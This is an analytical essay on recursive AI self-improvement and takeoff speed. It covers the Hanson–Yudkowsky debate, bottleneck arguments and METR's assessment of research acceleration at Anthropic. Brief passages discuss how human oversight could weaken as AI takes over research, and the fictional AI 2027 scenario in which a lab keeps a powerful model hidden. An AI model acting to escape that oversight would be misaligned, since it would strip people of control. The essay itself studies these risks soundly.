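Earlier technologies have had similar loops. Better chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. As with Google's search engine, the strength of the loop depends on how much of its makers' work the product can do. If a new AI system halves the time its tasks take, a project finishes 5 per cent sooner when those tasks are 10 per cent of the work, and 50 per cent sooner when they are all of it. The loop therefore strengthens as people hand over more tasks, even if each improvement in the AI is no larger than the last.

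Capability growth could still slow because improvements may get harder to find, experiments need compute and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. Companies can shorten that wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. In the scenario AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain does this with Agent-2, updating it every day.

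### Why the loop can run before any release

None of the four steps involves a customer. The company's own researchers set the tasks, its own computers run the experiments, and a new system can start work without a price, a public interface or a marketing plan. Software improvements suit this arrangement because the company can use them at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and construction.

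Anthropic's staff already had access to Claude Mythos Preview before its release, and the company's charts of its engineers' output mark the two dates separately. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain goes further and doesn't release Agent-2 at all. It cites the model's dangers, but it also wants to concentrate on its own research. Only a small group of employees and officials, and some Chinese spies, know what the model can do.

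*Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines* also anticipated that a laboratory might spend months improving its AI with the AI's help until the system could continue by itself. To everyone outside, this would look like a sudden takeoff, so the appearance of one would be poor evidence that the AI had improved without human help. Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report how far they have automated their research, since most of the relevant data exists only inside the companies.

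The company still has to pay for chips and electricity, though, and it may need revenue to do so.

### What Anthropic hands over and what it keeps

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark say that the trend could lead to an AI system able to design and develop its own successor, but that Anthropic has not reached that point and may never reach it.

They compare the work Anthropic gives Claude, its AI model, with the work it gives people as they gain experience. A new employee fixes a specified fault. A more experienced one gets a goal and works out how to reach it, and the most senior decide which goals are worth pursuing. Claude now does much of the first two kinds of work. It writes most of the company's code, checks proposed changes for bugs, and runs experiments towards a goal that someone else set. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of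 thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the machines, and it found the faulty setting in about two hours.

People still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. In one safety project, Claude agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules.

Favaro and Clark consider the objection that the work people still do themselves may matter most. They answer that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never develops good judgement, each researcher can direct far more work than before. They also see early signs that its judgement is improving.

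This answer is partly right, but a small share of the work can take up a large share of the time. If setting directions took 5 per cent of a project's time and AI did everything else instantly, the project could go at most twenty times as fast, which would still be an enormous acceleration. In practice, other human tasks limit the speedup much earlier. Anthropic has already found that its staff can't review code as fast as Claude helps to produce it. The company has to keep finding and removing such bottlenecks for the loop to speed up.

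Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. Progress could stall, which they think unlikely. AI could do most of the development while people set directions and judge results, which is where they think the evidence points. Or AI could build its own successors, at a pace that depends on compute and on how quickly it finds better algorithms. Then people would mostly oversee and check the work. Developers would still supply the machines and the permission, but they would do very little of the research.

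### Keeping people in on purpose

Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, propose in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that companies build AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing problems to analysing errors, rather than try to remove people from the process as quickly as possible. They argue that this approach, which they call "co-improvement", would be both faster and safer.

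Weston and Foerster argue that collaboration between people and AI would speed up progress, because AI can't yet fully improve itself and the two are good at different things. Past leaps in AI usually needed both a new method and new data, such as the AlexNet network and the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures it learned from. Researchers found these combinations after many dead ends, so anything that makes researchers better should bring the next one sooner. Weston and Foerster accept that AI already helps with research, but say this is mostly a by-product of general improvement. Companies made AI much better at coding by working on that skill directly, and could do the same for collaboration with new tests and training data.

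Involving people at every step is arguably safer because it gives them more chances to steer. An autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, such as "solving AI" with no regard for what people need.

The speed argument holds only while people and AI together do better research than AI alone, which in Cotra's terms means until AI research reaches supremacy. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, and they expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Their position paper has no experiment comparing the two approaches. The safety argument could still hold once the speed argument no longer does, but a company would then have to give up some speed to follow it.

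### How much of a choice is takeoff speed?

If AI's growth depends on help that developers give willingly, developers can also give less of it. A company could finish testing a new system before using it for research, limit the compute for automated experiments, or require a person to approve each training run. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres.

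In the best-guess scenario of Davidson's model, using AI to speed up research and the economy shortens takeoff by roughly seven years. Avoiding that speedup would require everyone to forgo AI's help, which no single company can bring about. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind, so if it stopped while they carried on, its lead would last a few months. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Takeoff speed is therefore a choice for the leading developers as a group much more than for any one of them, and a company that wants a slower takeoff can't achieve it unless it can trust the others to slow down too.

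The choice also gets harder to exercise as the loop speeds up. At OpenBrain's multiplier of 4, if a committee deliberates for three months while research continues, algorithms will advance as much as they would have in a year at the old human pace. People who do less of the research may also lose the expertise to notice that something has gone wrong. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before an intelligence explosion begins, and warn that it may be too late to act afterward.

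Researchers would be the first to lose the chance to withhold their help, since their refusal matters only until AI can replace them. Whoever controls the computers could still refuse after that.

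## The case that bottlenecks keep growth slow and shared

A company that hands all its research to AI still buys chips, power and much else from other companies, and builds on outsiders' ideas. Robin Hanson's case against a sudden takeoff starts from this dependence. Later sceptics have added that, inside the company, a larger AI workforce may produce much less extra progress than its size suggests. If the sceptics are right, no AI system will outpace the institutions around it, because it will keep needing them.

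### UberTool and the economics of innovation

The published 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky opens with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its founders have found a set of tools that improve one another. Tool A helps make a better tool B, which helps make a better A. The company keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to wait until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

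Hanson thought the closest real case to UberTool was Douglas Engelbart's team, which he used as a counterexample to Yudkowsky. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that a preview of modern software would have made much difference. Most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should be able to do what UberTool could not.

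This argument rests on Hanson's reading of innovation research, which is that most value comes from many small improvements and that the rare big ones usually need many small ones to support them. A project working alone would therefore need a huge advantage to keep up with competitors who share their improvements.

Hanson also looked at the last three times growth suddenly and lastingly sped up, which were the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced almost all their relatives. When farming reached Europe, the invading farmers supplied only about 20 to 50 per cent of the later population, because the locals copied them. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little advantage over the rest of Western Europe. His explanation is that copying got easier and economies became more interdependent, so a winner's gains also went to its suppliers.

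Three cases are little evidence for a trend, and Hanson called them a useful but weak guide. Yudkowsky objected that throughout the whole economic record, nobody had made human brains bigger or faster. He asked whether the last fifty years would have gone the same way if the researchers themselves had been running on the latest computer chips.

He also argued that a better tool, such as Google's search engine, helps a team only in proportion to how much of the team's work it does, and that the same applies to trade. If a company makes only 1 per cent of the progress it uses and trades for the rest, becoming 50 per cent more productive gives it just 0.5 per cent more progress.

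The two men agreed that a project could get well ahead of the rest of the world only if it produced most of what drove its own progress, but they disagreed about whether an AI project could do that. Hanson doubts a scenario in which a single AI has a small team and resources that are tiny on a global scale, in a passage quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016). His argument is harder to apply to today's leading companies, which are large and whose own staff and models find many of their software improvements, though they still get their hardware from the world economy.

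Dependence on others doesn't guarantee slow growth, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes AI progress with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. The effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. Burtsev finds that sharing can lift a whole field above 1 even if no single organisation is above 1 on its own.

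Suppose there are three laboratories, and each improvement leads to 0.6 further improvements in the laboratory that made it and 0.3 in each of the other two. In a laboratory working alone, one improvement would lead to 0.6 more, then 0.36, then 0.22, and the effect would die out. Across all three laboratories, it would lead to 1.2 more, then 1.44, then 1.73. Growth in this example is explosive and shared, and any laboratory that cut itself off would lose it.

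### How the predictions of 2008 turned out

About fifteen years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the predictions that events had already tested, according to whose followers would have been more surprised by each outcome.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Better prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
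| Which comes first, AI or computer emulations of human brains? | Emulations, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, once designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help other projects? | Yes | Mostly no | Hanson |
| What matters more for progress? | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Algorithms | Hanson |

The verdict was that Hanson "probably does a little better", though different weightings could give anything from a tie to a clear win.

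Hanson's correct predictions bear most on takeoff. AI designs converged, as he predicted, enough that engineers can sometimes merge two related models by averaging their internal numbers. Progress came largely from running old methods on far more hardware, and the computing power used for training runs doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human one.

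None of this tests the main prediction, since no AI had reached the level at which Yudkowsky expected the sudden rise. The result on sharing may also reflect a time when developers were more open. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that when METR assessed Anthropic's progress in November 2026, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help other companies. Yudkowsky wrongly expected AI systems to be too different to share improvements, but secrecy could still prevent sharing.

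### The slowest step

Bottlenecks inside a company are easier to put into numbers. Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI can do 90 days' worth of the work, and nothing can speed up the other 10. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so AI can make it at most ten times as fast.

This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fraction *f* of the work gets *n* times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

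1 / [(1 − f) + f/n]

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI's part 10 times faster | AI's part 100 times faster | AI's part instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Making AI ten times faster again hardly matters when it does half the work, but helps a great deal when it does 99 per cent.

The usual reply is that the bottleneck changes as more of the work is automated. Suppose the 10 slow days consist of six days of people checking code and four days of waiting for two training runs. Checking code was a small part of the original 100 days, so nobody had much reason to automate it, but now it is most of the project. If AI takes it over, the project takes four days, which is 25 times as fast as it was originally.

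The company can also rearrange the work. Amdahl's law assumes that a project keeps the same mix of tasks, but when analysis takes almost no time, it makes sense to do much more of it and run fewer experiments. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical blog post from the time of GPT-4, grants that superhuman researchers might get more out of each experiment, or work out how to design a large model from tests on small ones. If better planning let one training run replace two, the project would take two days and go 50 times as fast.

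Some steps will be hard to speed up. A training run may have to last two days, and a company may require human approval precisely because it is slow. Ord shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date, as in the most extreme forecasts, only if the generation time (the time one round of improvement takes) rapidly approaches zero. A step that always takes two days rules this out, but growth could still be faster than exponential.

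Even the original tenfold limit is only weakly reassuring, because a field that moves ten times as fast makes a decade's progress in a year.

### More agents, more repetition

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is becoming central to building better AI, but expects friction to use up more of the benefit as companies add agents and computing power.

He starts with management. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some people can use 30 or 40, but few could come up with 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same difficulty soon enough. Copies of the same or similar models also tend to have the same ideas, so 10,000 of them working on one problem may mostly repeat one another. Salvaggio compares the result to the howl of a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. He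 thinks a laboratory would need agents that differ from each other, which is possible but harder than launching more copies.

Naam (2026) draws a similar conclusion from experiments with groups of agents in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* Adding agents helps a group solve many problems faster but does much less to help it solve harder ones, and the benefit may stop growing altogether. Naam notes that models predicting an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains from extra agents.

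In his introduction to the same post, the blogger Noah Smith mentions a case that seems to count against this view. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and many people credit a large swarm of agents. One success doesn't show how much the number of agents mattered, and a swarm could do well in mathematics but badly in AI research, where checking an idea may take a costly experiment. Still, the claim that swarms only do easy things faster is now hard to defend.

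Coordination costs also limit the gains from adding copies of an AI much more than the gains from making each copy better. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in his debate with Hanson. A human brain is four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees together can't do what one person can, because separate brains are bad at combining their efforts. He concluded that one large, well-integrated AI might outperform a community of human researchers. A company that finds its 10,000 agents repeating each other's work could use the same chips to run fewer, more capable ones, if it knows how to build them.

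Lambert also sees office politics as a source of friction. Computing power is expensive, so research leaders will keep arguing over which projects get it. He doesn't think this slows progress much, but it makes him doubt that an AI would ever get billions of dollars' worth of computing power to experiment with in isolation from people.

### Systems that get harder to improve

Lambert also borrows Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake" argument, which holds that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. A leading AI model has to be good at many things at once, and a change that raises one score can lower others. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the challenge in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. Agents are good at raising a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work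 together. He remembers excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about software that would find better model designs automatically, but it never changed his job.

Good evidence suggests that research gets harder. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of industries, products and firms. But each improvement can take more work than the last and still arrive sooner. If the work needed rises by 20 per cent each time, and the workforce grows by 50 per cent in between, the next improvement takes 80 per cent as long. For the complexity brake to hold, difficulty has to grow faster than the effective workforce, which is a much harder condition to meet when companies can copy their AI researchers.

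Training data is an example of a bottleneck that can move. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* warned that human writing was unlikely to take AI far beyond human ability, and that companies were already running short of the best of it. Companies have since partly got round this by using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which does not need expert solutions written by people. A model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. Salvaggio credits the method with much of the past year's improvement in coding and mathematics, but points out that it works only where a program can check the answer. Companies therefore need fewer human examples than the blog post predicted, but more reliable ways of judging work that a program cannot check.

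### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

Because of that need for judgement, Salvaggio's main question is what the word "self" refers to. A system that improves without people needs an automatic signal for which changes are improvements. Something has to produce that signal and replace it when it stops being useful. If people do this, the "self" that improves includes them as well as the system.

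He supports this with a study from the summer of 2026. In the study, AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but didn't see the papers themselves. The agents had to design the experiments, run them and interpret the results, and human researchers then graded the work. The agents could handle the engineering but did badly at the rest. They made poor use of feedback and carried on with approaches that had obviously failed. This is strong evidence that the agents of mid-2026 couldn't do open-ended research alone, but it gives little indication of how long the weakness will last.

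The broad definition of recursive self-improvement, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also uses, allows people to be part of the loop. On that definition, Salvaggio's point affects who can drive growth but doesn't make it slow. If the staff choose the signals, the company as a whole may improve very quickly, even though its AI couldn't keep improving without them.

### Does an explosion show in the data?

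In September 2026, the science fiction author and futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the measurements so far don't point to an explosion. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

The strength of a feedback loop depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. Suppose that making AI 1 per cent better raises a laboratory's research output by 0.5 per cent, and that each 1 per cent of extra output makes AI 0.3 per cent better. A 1 per cent improvement in AI then leads to a further improvement of 0.15 per cent (0.5 × 0.3), then one of about 0.02 per cent, and so on towards zero. The loop would have to be nearly seven times stronger for each improvement to lead to another of the same size. Cunningham and colleagues analyse AI progress by multiplying the effects within each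 loop in this way. They conclude that the loops are too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be strengthening.

Naam cites figures from OpenAI, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If 124 times the tokens meant that AI did its part of the work 124 times as fast, Amdahl's law would imply that this part was only about 38 per cent of the whole. This estimate is rough because tokens measure input, and some may go towards better experiments rather than more of them. Even so, the gap suggests that estimates of research progress based on the amount of AI activity may be too high.

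He also saw no sign of runaway progress. Less than two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks about twice as fast as in earlier years. It attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio objects that benchmarks favour tasks with checkable answers. The objection is fair, but AI-driven acceleration of this size weakens Naam's case, at least for Anthropic.

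A growth curve alone can't show whether the self-improvement loop now sustains itself. Burtsev points out that progress can be rapid without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. Naam himself says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### The pace of institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the bottleneck is outside the laboratory, because AI will spread only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change. They compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around the motors, which took decades.

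Many AI researchers seem to expect a long delay of this kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of them. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to put the machines to work. The 69-year gap is hard to take literally, though, since the median forecast for full automation was 2164 in the previous survey. The researchers may not have thought about the two questions together.

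Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, like Davidson's reasons for delay, applies mainly to impact takeoff. Slow adoption would hold back capability mostly by reducing the revenue that pays for research.

### "Slower than an explosion" is not "slow"

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that predictions of superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go. Most of the sceptics in this section doubt the speed, though several still expect a great deal from AI.

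In 2008, Hanson thought the next great change in growth might take a few years at most, after which the world economy would grow with a doubling time between a week and a month. Doubling every month multiplies output about 4,000 times in a year. But he disputed that a single project would take most of the gains.

Lambert expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential, but he also expects socially destabilising changes within a few years and thinks AI could become able to replace most remote workers. Naam expects AI to advance far faster than nearly any other technology. Smith, who published Naam's posts, thinks the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not there is an intelligence explosion. By November 2026 he had come to doubt that discussions of AI safety should centre on that question, as he wrote in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

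People who expect a fast takeoff can also accept some of the bottlenecks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has long argued that AI models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

Growth can also be fast and still depend on people. If AI cut the 100-day project to 10 days, all spent on human judgement that no AI could supply, the project would go ten times as fast but would still stop without people.

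## How much AI research still needs people

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research they hand over to AI. By May 2026 AI was writing over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code, and an outside evaluator later judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Google DeepMind also has AI write most of its code, but it found no significant speed-up. Both results can be right, because the share of code that AI writes, how much faster staff work and how much faster AI improves are different quantities. None of them measures how much progress would continue if the staff left.

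### What the companies have handed over

By Anthropic's figures, the share of its research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. People were still closely involved in about three quarters of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate compute. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures.

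Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The remaining 12 per cent isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26 per cent, since a code change can be a one-line fix and research includes much besides code. DeepMind's position may be changing. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that The News International reported in late November.

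OpenAI reported on its own research acceleration in September 2026. Its researchers' use of AI had grown far more than the number of experiments they ran, according to OpenAI figures that Naam cited that month.

### From code to faster researchers

Suppose a researcher spends half of each week coding, and AI takes over 80 per cent of the coding. The time this saves depends on how long the researcher takes to check the AI's code. If checking takes as long as writing the code would have, the researcher saves no time. If checking takes no time, the same work takes 60 per cent of a week, so the researcher is about 1.7 times as fast.

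The amount of code is more informative. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR used this to estimate "researcher uplift", meaning how many times faster researchers would have to do everything in their jobs to produce the same gain. Kwa (2026) started with a standard economic formula:

researcher uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time once spent coding)

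If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes that code and other work, such as thinking and planning, can partly replace each other. Kwa varied how easily they can do so, and the answer hardly changed.

| Code and other research work are... | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
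|---|---|---|---|
| Strong complements | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| In between | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Close substitutes | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If coding and other research work are complements, researchers respond to faster coding by moving to other work. Code output can then rise eightfold only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for the rest of the job. If they are substitutes, researchers code nearly all day, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain the extra code. Research cannot need the two in fixed proportions, because then even instant coding could only double the amount of code.

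Kwa's main worry is that eight times as much code may not be eight times as useful. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. People also use AI to produce code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a program that maps a project's dependencies, and some may write more code because it has become fun. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 after allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code.

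Others at METR disagreed. Nate Rush thought that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that low-value code might inflate the total by another factor of two, leaving about 2.5 times as much real code. The formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush also objected to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single measure. A commenter on Kwa's post added that writing code more easily lets a team test more product ideas but doesn't raise the share that are good.

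Kwa partly answered the point about wordiness. Code per contributor was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times that old level over the next two quarters. Wordiness is unlikely to explain most of the later rise, but low-value code still could, since better models make it easier to produce.

Staff surveys don't settle how much AI speeds up research. In March 2026, the median respondent to Anthropic's survey reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. In its own survey, METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and in the value of work, but warned that people find complex quantitative questions hard to answer accurately. In the early-2025 trial, developers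 thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many more developers refused to take part in METR's next trial because they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably made the measured speed-up from AI too small.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

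Faster researchers still need compute to test their ideas. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in research compute)^0.45

With compute held fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 is needed to double its speed. Under Rush's more pessimistic assumptions, research becomes only about 1.3 times as fast, which would be easy to miss in a noisy measure of AI progress. DeepMind could therefore have AI write most of its code, benefit from it, and still see no significant acceleration.

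### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on the speed of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators were at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half full-time posts. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered some unreleased models, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's systems.

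METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

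Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, the 1.9 partly reflects a poor baseline.

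Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

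Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could speed up other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising the redactions.

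The estimate of 1.9 is good evidence that something sped up at Anthropic. The 80 per cent figure is much weaker evidence for outsiders, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

Capabilities have sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI found strong evidence of an acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

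More compute for research is another possible explanation for the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but experiments use compute too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. If research labour and research compute both quadruple, then by Greenblatt's formula research output also quadruples, which is two doublings. Labour accounts for 1.1 of them and compute for 0.9. Tadepalli calculates that counting the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent.

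Anthropic would then depend on bigger clusters as well as better AI researchers for the extra progress. But steady growth in compute can't explain an acceleration by itself. Research compute would have to have grown *faster* than before, and *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) assumes that it did not. Anthropic's total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year (You), but that total includes serving customers. Several years of figures for research compute alone would settle the disagreement.

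If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than two. Cotra works backwards from the result:

1. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each normally supplies half, and compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for anything from two to three times.
2. Finding better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
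3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's guess for the uplift today is about 10.

She compares this to every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, but self-reports are too unreliable to confirm her estimate, which is itself uncertain.

The gap between Cotra's estimate and Kwa's 2.5 is smaller than it looks. Kwa estimated only the speed of research, and did so for the spring, before several more months of model improvements. Cotra's calculation also includes training compute, which AI labour doesn't increase. Under the first two steps of her reasoning, Kwa's original uplift of 2.8 would make software improve about 1.7 times as fast, but would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

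### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research rather than to growth in compute or other inputs.

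In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview that it was "well short" of such a doubling. In August, it said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

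In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked substantial acceleration *before* full automation, and that its staff survey was weak evidence about the overall risk. METR still accepted the February report's conclusion, based on other evidence.

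In early November, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amended filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that observed progress had already been enough to cross the threshold.

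Anthropic can meet this threshold while its researchers remain indispensable, because the threshold concerns the pace of research. The threshold also excludes growth in compute. In Kwa's example, compute grows eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. Research would then move about five times as fast, although AI labour alone would have only just doubled its pace.

### The work that still needs people

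METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and by that measure some abilities were still improving exponentially. The tests added much longer and more open-ended tasks than METR had used before.

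Models did poorly on some of the open-ended tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring, and Anthropic's staff still make similar decisions about research. The tests used public models, though, and companies have stronger ones in-house.

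The remaining human work could shrink quickly. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Davidson also thinks full automation is closer than he did before METR's assessment. But a trend that starts at 1 per cent probably began with the work that was easiest to hand over, so the last quarter may take much longer to automate than the first.

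### What would happen without the staff?

Researcher uplift compares people who have AI with people who don't. It doesn't measure AI working without people, so even an uplift of 10 doesn't show how much research AI could do alone. In Kwa's basic formula, people still do the non-coding half of research. If none of that half gets done without the staff, research stops no matter how much code the AI can write.

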